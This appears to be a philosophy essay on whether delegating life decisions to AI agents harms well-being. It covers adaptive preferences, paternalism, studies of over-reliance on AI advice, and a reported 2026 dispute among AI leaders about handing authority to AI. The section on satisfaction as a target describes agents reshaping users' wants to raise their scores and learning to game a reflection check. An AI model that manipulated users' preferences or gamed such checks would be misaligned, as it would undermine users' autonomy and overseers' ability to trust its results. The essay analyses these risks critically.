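Together, these answers resemble Maya's choice of a pension fund. Many people seem to value living in reality to some extent, but to give it up if the machine offers enough extra pleasure. That counts against strict hedonism, but it also suggests that a large enough gain in pleasure could make up for losing something else of value.

Ben isn't in a tank, however. His children, his mortgage and his holidays are real, so he has kept most of what people are afraid of losing when they refuse the machine. People do seem more willing to accept artificial pleasure if it leaves them in the real world. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 29% of answers favoured pleasure when a machine supplied it, and 53% when a pill did. (A pill is also more familiar than a tank, which may explain part of the difference.)

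Nozick's "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced, is much closer to an AI agent. If Ben's agent reliably acts on his commitments, it does this for his finances. Nozick thinks that even such a machine would leave something out. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* quotes his conclusion that we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves". That is the best short statement of what might be wrong with Ben's life, but the surveys covered tanks and pills, not result machines. Someone might happily let a machine file their tax return but not write their novel.

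Status quo bias also affects how people judge delegation. Cleo and people who run their own lives may each recoil from the other's way of living because it is unfamiliar, so neither reaction is very good evidence about which life is better.

### Counting satisfied wants

Desire theorists have an easy reply to the experience machine. Someone in the machine who wants to write a novel hasn't written one, so the desire is unsatisfied however happy the person feels. But this reply doesn't cover the few people who do want to plug in, and by this standard they would be right to. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is also a serious one for desire theorists.

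The trouble in Ben's case is that he no longer wants some things he used to want. Suppose he once wanted ten things concerning his affairs and got six of them. He never managed to understand his mortgage, plan for retirement, finish his taxes early or beat the stock market. He has since stopped wanting those four things and two of the six he got, and he gets all four things he still wants.

| | Ben before | Ben now |
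|---|---|---|
| Wants | 10 | 4 |
| Satisfied wants | 6 | 4 |
| Frustrated wants | 4 | 0 |
| Proportion satisfied | 60% | 100% |

If well-being is the number of satisfied wants, Ben was better off before, when he had six rather than four. If it is the proportion of wants satisfied, or if the aim is to have as few frustrated wants as possible, he is better off now. None of these measures is very attractive. A person could raise the number of satisfied wants by developing a craving for tap water every ten minutes. Measured by proportion, someone whose only want is satisfied does better than someone who gets 99 of the 100 things they want, and a person could avoid frustrated wants altogether by wanting nothing.

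A more sensible method is to weigh each want by its strength and subtract the frustrated ones from the satisfied ones. Suppose every satisfied want has a strength of 5, so Ben now scores 20. If his four frustrated wants each had a strength of 2, he used to score 30 minus 8, or 22, and is now slightly worse off. If they each had a strength of 5, he used to score 30 minus 20, or 10, and his well-being has doubled. So a desire theorist can't tell whether Ben gained without knowing how strong his frustrated wants were.

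Even this method counts only the wants he has at the time. *The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. None of her wants is frustrated again, and she becomes lethargic because she has no reason to change anything. A desire theorist who only adds up satisfied wants has to recommend the operation.

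To avoid this, the theorist needs a way to tell good changes of desire from bad ones. Judging a change by the wants a person had beforehand would rule out nearly all of them, including the change in a child who stops wanting to be an astronaut. Judging it by the wants she has afterwards leads straight back to the surgery, because she will be delighted with the result. (Elster's figures for the Industrial Revolution raise the same problem for a whole society.)

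Forrester also considers requiring new wants to be a coherent extension of old ones. That would rule out the operation, which changes everything at once, but he objects that his own adult desires aren't a coherent extension of those he had at five. The requirement is even less helpful in Ben's case, because his wants changed in small steps, each coherent enough with the last. If small coherent changes are always acceptable, enough of them could lead a person to almost any state.

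Forrester's solution is that satisfying a want does a person more good the more worth wanting its object is. The surgery fails by this standard because the patient comes to want injustice and stagnation along with everything else. Ben does much better, because he still wants his children to do well at school and his knee to stop hurting, and he acts on those wants. On this account, his life has become worse only if what he stopped wanting was more worth wanting than what replaced it. Understanding his mortgage may have been more worth wanting, but beating the stock market probably wasn't. Forrester accepts that adding this standard means giving up the idea that a person's own desires settle what is good for them, which attracted many people to desire theories.

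### Preferring something without wanting it

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that philosophers can avoid much of this trouble by separating preferences from desires. Nussbaum and other critics tend to use "desire" to mean something a person feels, such as a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after thinking it through with the relevant information. People can therefore prefer things they don't desire. Baber gives the example of her own dieting, which has trained her not to yearn for Stilton. She would still eat it if it weren't fattening, and she would be better off if somebody invented a convincing low-calorie version.

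The fox is in a similar position. According to Baber, the fox never stopped preferring the grapes, since he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. His best outcome was getting the grapes, the next best was going without and feeling calm about it, and the worst was going without and feeling frustrated. By talking himself out of the desire, he moved from the worst outcome to the middle one, which was the best he could do.

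Baber reads the story of Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala, in the same way. Nussbaum took Jayamma's lack of protest as a sign that her preferences had adapted. Baber sees a sensible woman who would take a better job if anyone offered one, but knows that nobody will and doesn't waste energy being upset. On this reading, Jayamma still wants better pay, so a utilitarian who counts preferences has good reason to improve conditions at the kiln. Baber complains that Nussbaum only guessed at what Jayamma thought about her rights. Baber is also guessing about Jayamma's preferences, though it is a safe guess that a badly paid labourer would accept higher wages.

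Such guesses are less reliable with delegation. Suppose Dev's bank reopened its counters tomorrow. If he would go back to using them, he has preferred doing his own banking all along, and he is worse off than he was before they closed, whatever he says about paperwork. If he would happily let the agent carry on, his disposition has changed, and on Baber's theory none of his preferences is being frustrated. She accepts that people's preferences do sometimes adapt, but thinks this is rarer than philosophers suppose.

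Ben is living as he prefers if he would still delegate with his old skills restored. Baber also says that people can have preferences for things they have never thought of, as when a student who would love Sanskrit takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit. Cleo might likewise prefer, without knowing it, to plan her own life. But nobody can tell what she would choose with full information until she has some, and she would probably have to get it by planning her own life for a while.

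### Is agency on the list?

An objective-list theorist can say that Ben is worse off even if he enjoys his life more, gets everything he wants and would turn down any alternative. If the list contains only health, friendship, pleasure and knowledge, he may be doing well, because he has more time for his friends and has lost only some knowledge of his finances. He has lost more if agency is on the list too.

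One reason to count agency as part of well-being is intuition, as in Nozick's remark about living as an active verb. Breakey gives a less direct reason. People adjust their wants to many grim circumstances, but when nothing they do makes any difference, they tend instead to stay unhappy and stop trying, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Breakey takes this as a hint that control over at least some parts of life is a need, since people can't simply stop having a need.

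This supports putting some kind of control on the list, but it doesn't obviously help a critic of Ben, who isn't passive and miserable. If failing to adapt to the loss of something suggests that a person needs it, Ben's success in adapting suggests that he didn't need control over his paperwork. The argument applies better to someone whose agent has taken over so much that nothing she says or does changes her week. If she became listless, and not just relaxed, that would be a warning sign even if she said she was content.

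Agency may also belong on the list because other goods depend on it. Many objective-list theorists include achievement, which people can't delegate. An AI agent can get Ben a better mortgage, but it can't make getting the mortgage his achievement. Friendship also depends partly on what people do themselves. If an agent remembers every birthday and writes every message, Ben's friends receive more cards than before, but he has done less for them. So a theorist who leaves agency off the list may still have to count some of its loss as a loss of achievement or friendship.

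How much each item on the list counts also matters. Few people count choosing a good insurance policy as an achievement, so Ben lost little by handing that over, and he gained evenings that he spends with friends. Someone who let an agent write her novel, raise her children and choose her causes would lose a great deal on the same list. Objective-list theorists rarely give exact weights, so they will agree more readily about her than about people whose cases fall between hers and Ben's.

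### In defence of adaptation

Dropping a want can be a loss, but defenders of adaptive preferences point out that keeping a hopeless one also does harm. Breakey describes four ways it makes people unhappy: they are disappointed when they fail, they worry beforehand because success is out of their hands, the wanting itself can be unpleasant, like an itch, and the hopeless want competes with others for time and attention. Dev went through all of this while writing angry letters to the banks, and he has been sleeping better since he stopped.

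A hedonist has to count these gains, and most other theorists would too. They also give people a reason to endorse the change on reflection, as Bruckner's test requires. Giving up on things one could have had is harder to defend. A student who never applies to university so that no university can reject her has avoided disappointment, but she may have given up too much to do so.

A want that began badly can also become important to a person later. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game, and anyone who stopped her playing would harm her. The same could be true of Dev. If he used the hours his agent freed to start a cycling club that is now at the centre of his life, making him do his own banking again would take away something that matters more to him than banking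 ever did.

One possible explanation comes from Dale Dorsey. As Forrester describes his view, what counts towards a person's well-being is the set of beliefs about value that would survive an effort to make them all fit together. An adapted want can pass that test. Dev's liking for his agent might at first have been a grudging response to the banks, and he could have dropped it without changing anything else in his outlook. By now it may support his friendships, his fitness and his idea of a good weekend. A person loses a lot when a want this deep is removed, wherever it came from.

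Still, the harm in taking tennis away from Amy doesn't show that her parents did her a favour.

### Bad beforehand and good afterwards

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change people so much that different things become good for them. Having a child is the usual example. A new parent comes to care about things that didn't interest her a year earlier, and she couldn't have known in advance what that would be like.

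Some invented numbers show how this applies to Ben. Suppose that if he had kept running his own affairs over the past ten years, he would have become good at it and grown to love it, and his life would now be worth 10 to him. Instead he gradually handed everything over and became someone whose life is worth 7. If he took it all back today, he would have no skill at running his affairs and no interest in it, and his life would be worth 4.

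Delegating is better for Ben as he is now, by 7 to 4, though the other path was better for him as he was ten years ago, by 10 to 7. These judgements don't conflict, because they compare different pairs of lives. A sister could consistently warn him against the agent at the start and help him choose a good one now. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be true on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. The numbers could stand for pleasure, satisfied desires or items on an objective list. They can differ over time even on an objective list, because a person's abilities help determine which items he can attain.

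The example depends on the 10 and the 4. If Ben would only ever have been a bored and mediocre bookkeeper, the 10 should be a 5, and drifting into delegation was good for him from both points of view. The 4 may describe only the first few months. If he would reach 9 after a year of practice, taking his affairs back would be better for him even now, and his present contentment would mostly show that he hasn't thought past those difficult months.

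Unlike a new parent, Ben also never went through a dramatic event. The warning that delegation would be worse for his earlier self was useful only while he was still that self, and during those years he was making small decisions about things like a renewal or a calendar. The argument is more useful to people who are about to get an agent and can still ask what sort of person they are likely to become, a position Cleo was never in.

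Someone might object that Ben's former values should still count. *Remaining True to Ourselves* considers a harder case, in which families must decide what is now good for patients who have lost much of their mental ability. It argues that neither a person's past outlook nor their present one has exclusive authority. Ben's mind is sound, so his present outlook has a much stronger claim than the patients' present outlooks do. His earlier views may still deserve consideration, particularly on matters that he understood then and doesn't now.

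### Asking people who know both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed a way to settle such comparisons. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who have experienced both would choose. He uses this test to defend the claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, arguing that a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

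The test seems simple to apply to delegation. It excludes the preferences of Cleo and of anyone who has never used an agent. Ana and Ben have lived both with and without one, and both prefer to delegate.

But Mill would probably disqualify Ben. He noticed that many people who start out with high aspirations later settle for idleness, and he thought they had lost the ability to enjoy higher pleasures before they chose lower ones. The capacity for nobler feelings, he wrote, is "a very tender plant", which dies if people don't use it. Ben remembers managing his money, but he may no longer be able to enjoy doing so, in which case he can't compare the two lives fairly.

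But people can also lose the ability to enjoy delegating. Someone who has controlled every detail of her life for forty years may be unable to enjoy being looked after. If she tries an agent for a month, she will spend it checking the agent's work and conclude that delegating is exhausting. She is no better a judge than Ben. If Mill's followers exclude him for having lost the taste for deciding but count her judgment, they have decided the result in advance. If they exclude both, the only judges left are people like Ana, who can enjoy either life, and she may be too unusual to speak for anyone else.

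Comparing whole lives is even harder. In objecting to Dorsey, Forrester points out that each person has lived only one life, so nobody can compare two from experience. Someone who decided everything until 40 can know what it is like to delegate at 50, but that is different from knowing what Cleo's life is like.

A weaker test is to have people switch between the two ways of living and see whether both groups prefer the same one. Suppose researchers recruited 100 people who had always run their own affairs and 100 who had delegated for years, and had them all switch for long enough to get used to it. The delegators would need lessons and patience. Each person would then say which way they wanted to live from then on. If 80 people in each group wanted their old life back, the result would probably reflect a preference for the familiar. If 80 in each group wanted to keep the new one, they might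 have adapted again. But if 70 in each group chose delegating, that would be fairly good evidence that it suited them better. If 70 in each group chose to run their own affairs, that would be equally good evidence in favor of doing so.

The groups might well agree about some decisions and not others, for instance by wanting an agent for insurance but not for choosing friends. Their votes couldn't settle whether agency belongs on an objective list, since list theorists think people can be wrong about that even after trying everything. Some long-term delegators might also never relearn enough to enjoy deciding, so the researchers would have to report how many of the 100 had relearned enough before counting anyone's vote.

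## May others act against a contented wish to delegate?

Suppose the 200 people did switch lives, and 70 in each group then chose to run their own affairs. That would be evidence that Ben is missing something, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to close his account. An adult who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons may die, but most people still think a doctor would wrong her by forcing one on her. Anyone who wants to interfere with Ben has to show that interfering would restore what he has lost and do enough good to justify any harm. They also have to show that they are the right person to do it, since his sister can nag him about his budget in ways that his government can't.

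Some actions can be justified even if the delegator hasn't lost anything. A government could make Dev's bank reopen its counters because the bank treats customers unfairly, whatever Dev now thinks of paperwork.

### The case for leaving people alone

Someone who makes Ben take back his finances because deciding is good for him is making another decision for him, which is an odd way to promote his agency. Overruling him also treats him as unfit to judge his own life, which is insulting even if the critic has the facts right.

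A person who wants to delegate often knows their own interests better than a critic does. Mill argued that people care more about their own well-being than anyone else does and know far more about it, whereas outsiders rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, accuses the journalist Ezra Klein of this kind of mistake. Klein worried about people handing over their lives to AI one rational decision at a time, and gave the example of his father, a mathematician who saw OpenAI's systems solve his field's central problems in an afternoon. Fondacaro accepts that this is a real loss for the father, but thinks mainly people at the top of the hierarchy see the problem this way. People who write about agency tend to have jobs with a lot of it, and a night cleaner who comes home to a pile of forms may see an AI agent differently.

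People in power have also done great harm by calling other people's wants false. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use that claim to justify bullying them. Soviet psychiatrists, for example, confined dissidents on the pretext that their political convictions were symptoms of illness. But taking contentment at face value can mislead officials too, as the Bengal survey showed.

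### Letting the person answer

Khader's solution is that an outsider who suspects a preference is adaptive must test that suspicion in conversation with the people who hold the preference. They can correct the outsider's account of what they are doing and why, and they help to choose any remedy.

Ben's sister could do this over dinner. She might learn that he gave up his accounts so he could put his children to bed, and he might learn that his agent has been renewing an overpriced policy. They could agree that he will look at his spending twice a year. The method is harder for a government or a company with millions of users, and it doesn't settle what to do if Ben listens carefully and says no.

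Khader bases her account on flourishing and Terlazzo bases hers on autonomy, but each approach seems incomplete. Outsiders who consider only flourishing may distrust a harmful way of life even when someone chose it from several she took seriously, while those who consider only autonomy may end up investigating harmless tastes, such as a liking for the only breakfast a person has ever considered. One proposal is that a preference deserves scrutiny only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no alternative that she recognised and could seriously consider. Under this proposal, she judges whether an alternative was worth considering.

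By this standard, Ben's preference doesn't qualify, because he had a serious alternative for years and is flourishing by any minimal definition. Cleo may never have had a serious alternative, but she is flourishing in the same minimal sense. The proposal would cover someone raised as Cleo was, whose agent had arranged a life without friends and who had never imagined having any. Critics who think Ben has lost something important but not basic can still tell him so, but they can't treat his contentment as a sign that something is wrong.

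### From informing people to forbidding delegation

The more a response intrudes on people, the stronger the reason it needs.

| Response | What would justify it | Whom it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people what they have handed over | The information is accurate and worth their time | Ben |
| Keep a way to act without AI | People have a fair claim to it, or may all need it one day | Dev |
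| Ask for a judgement before showing the AI's | The person's own judgement matters enough to be worth the delay | Ben and Cleo |
| Require practice | Other people depend on the skill, or a child will need it | Cleo as a child |
| Forbid some delegation | It would cause grave or permanent harm that milder steps can't prevent | None of the four as adults |

People may need to be told how much they defer to AI, because they don't always notice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They weren't necessarily wrong to do so, since both options were defensible, but more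 than half then rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

But information can fail to help the people who need it. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) discusses evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who lack it. He also cites a large survey in which the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A monthly report on everything an agent has decided might trouble Ana, who has already thought through her choice to delegate, while Ben might delete it unread.

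Keeping a way to act without AI intrudes on banks and employers more than on delegators. Suppose a bank with a million customers spends $3 million a year to keep its counters open, and 20,000 people use them. That is $3 per customer, or $150 for each person who uses the counters. The other 980,000 are owed a reason for paying for something they don't use. One reason is that Dev has a fair claim to deal with his bank. The counters also serve as insurance, because any customer might need them if the agents failed or their terms became intolerable.

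Experimental evidence supports asking people to think before they see an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Together, these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who were shown the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least.

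Forming a view first only partly protects people from an agent's influence. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's lean had a 53-percentage-point effect on whether specialists abandoned a side they had already taken. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which AI asks questions and supports open-ended inquiry instead of steering people towards an answer. An agent might ask Ben what his savings are for before it invests them. But it shouldn't ask him to reflect on every insurance renewal, because then he might as well do the renewals himself.

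Compulsory practice needs a reason beyond Ben's own good. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith about machines whose advice is better than the decision-maker's judgment. Smith argues that each act of deference may be sound, yet over a career such acts can erode the ability to judge, so urging people to be braver won't help. He distinguishes people who decide their own affairs from officials who decide for others. Ben may decide for himself how much taking part in his own decisions matters. But a litigant has a claim to a decision by someone answerable for it, and the judge can't waive that claim for the litigant. A state could therefore require judges to practise deciding cases unaided without implying that private citizens must do their own accounts. If Ben managed his mother's money,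 she might have a similar claim on him. Children are a different case, since schools already make them practise skills they would rather skip.

Outright bans are the hardest to defend. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, judges policies by their effects on welfare and thinks the argument for coercion is stronger when all or most people choose badly. He usually prefers nudges when people differ, and would leave them alone when they are also well informed and unbiased. Ana and Ben use similar agents with different results, so a ban that helped him would hurt her. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism and, according to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, denies that an appeal to choice can always defeat it. Even if she is right, a general ban would require evidence that most people delegate too much, and nobody has that evidence. Narrow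 bans, such as refusing to enforce an irrevocable contract or stopping people from letting an agent cast their vote, are more plausible.

### Sunstein and the Cosmos Institute

Sunstein's hopes for AI rest on what he calls Choice Engines, which recommend options based on what a person reports about herself and her preferences. They can correct for missing information and for biases such as present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. Sunstein cites a study of car buyers who gave a dollar of discounted future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A Choice Engine could show such a buyer that paying $800 more now would save her $8,000 over ten years.

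A mildly paternalistic Choice Engine would recommend the efficient car, a stronger one would make the less efficient one harder to choose, for example by requiring extra clicks, and the strongest would forbid it. Sunstein generally wants to preserve freedom of choice because people's tastes differ, but he calls this only a presumption, which large enough harms to people's future selves could outweigh. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that Choice Engines can respect autonomy and dignity while improving people's lives, though he wants legal safeguards against manipulative ones.

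Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works. The institute, which trains and funds people building AI, objects that Sunstein treats Mill's defence of choice as mainly a claim that people know their own circumstances best. On that reading, a better-informed machine would weaken the case for choosing. But the reading leaves out Mill's comparison of judgement to a muscle, which needs exercise. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may still have every option but no longer be able to judge when to refuse a recommendation.

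The reply also questions Sunstein's standard. His engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, which requires some way to determine what counts as a bias. A buyer who turns down the efficient car may be neglecting her future self, or she may need the $800 for rent. If an engine classifies her choice as a bias, it is assessing her priorities as well as her arithmetic. Cosmos Institute calls the gradual transfer of such judgements "constitutional drift". Each recommendation shapes what she wants next, until she wants nearly everything the engine recommends and mistakes this for self-knowledge.

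The objection is strong against an engine that handles every important choice for years, and much weaker against one that helps someone buy a car every decade. The evidence is less one-sided than the essay suggests. The essay cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems and then 17% worse on an exam without it. The researchers also tested a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm. An engine could similarly explain the trade-off and let the buyer weigh it, though users might like that less. Even if the institute is right about the damage, it would need a further argument to justify stopping a willing adult from using an ordinary Choice Engine.

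### When satisfaction is the target

It makes sense to train or judge an AI system by its users' satisfaction as long as the system doesn't change what they want. Suppose a woman wants to make six of every ten decisions herself, and her agent leaves her two. If her dissatisfaction is the difference between what she wants and what she gets, it is 4. The company can bring it down to zero by giving four decisions back, or by having the agent get her used to making only two. A company that keeps whatever scores best could therefore change what its customers want without deciding to. It might also drop a design that made people think first, since the people who used such designs rated them poorly.

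In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) say this circularity affects most attempts to align AI with human preferences, because these attempts treat preferences as fixed targets. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals to identity and lasting values, and as changing as people act on them. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm view beforehand. They would therefore judge a system by how it changes people's preferences over time. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and approved by the person on reflection, and to leave people better able to deal with uncertainty.

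*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* reaches a similar conclusion. It would measure a system's value by the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities, compared with having no such system. It also sets critical thresholds below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss. A system might therefore count as a failure if it left a user very happy but no longer able to refuse anything.

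Both proposals give someone a great deal of power. Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as a control problem in which the system regulates how people's preferences develop, and one might reasonably ask who controls the system. Defenders of preference-based design can say that every system influences its users, including one whose designers have a theory of flourishing. Users didn't choose that theory, and satisfaction scores at least let them register a complaint. The scores also catch many obvious failures, such as an agent that books the wrong flight.

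A person's earlier preferences can also be used to check her later ones. The woman with the agent could record at the start how many decisions she hopes to be making in five years. If she wrote six and now wants two, someone could show her the old answer and ask what changed. She might have a good explanation, and nobody would need a list of what she ought to want. The company shouldn't train its agent on the results, though, or the agent may learn to produce good explanations. This check wouldn't work for Cleo, who would have no old answer.

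### The argument of November 2026

AI companies had the same disagreement in public in late November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

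Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a specific task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain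 in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Amodei's distinction is useful, since a person can let a car drive itself and still object to being ruled. But it is least clear in the cases that matter most here, where delegated tasks add up to control. Ben only ever handed over tasks, yet by the end only the agent was directing his finances. A society could likewise hand over the work of its tax offices, hospitals and courts without ever voting to let AI govern it.

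The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the month before that people in the industry accept a future run by machines because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. His remark bears on whether people would really be consenting, because those who come to like a future only because they believe they can't avoid it are close to the fox in the fable, even if their belief is false.

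### Can one generation consent for the next?

Suppose an electorate understands all this and votes by a large majority to let AI run its public services permanently. The voters may be entitled to give up their own say, but their decision would also bind their grandchildren, who haven't agreed to it.

Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem of whether one generation may bind the next in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years, when a majority of the adults who made them would be dead. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what their predecessors built, and that laws which kept expiring would cause chaos. Most countries follow Madison's view and let old laws stand until somebody changes them.

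That arrangement relies on later generations being able to notice that they dislike a law and replace it. People may resent a bad constitution they inherit, but they may be content with an inherited AI that has arranged their schooling. Their contentment would be weak evidence that their grandparents chose well, since the choice helped to produce it. They may also have no one who knows how to run a hospital or try a case without the AI, in which case a legal right to reverse the vote would be of little use for many years.

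Refusing to hand anything over would bind the next generation too. If today's voters banned AI from medicine to protect human judgement, some of their grandchildren would die of diseases AI could have cured, and the survivors might approve of the ban only because they had grown up admiring doctors. So the present generation can't avoid shaping what its successors want, but it can leave them a choice they could act on. For example, a country that let AI take over its courts could keep some human judges to try real cases for litigants who asked for one, and to train new judges.
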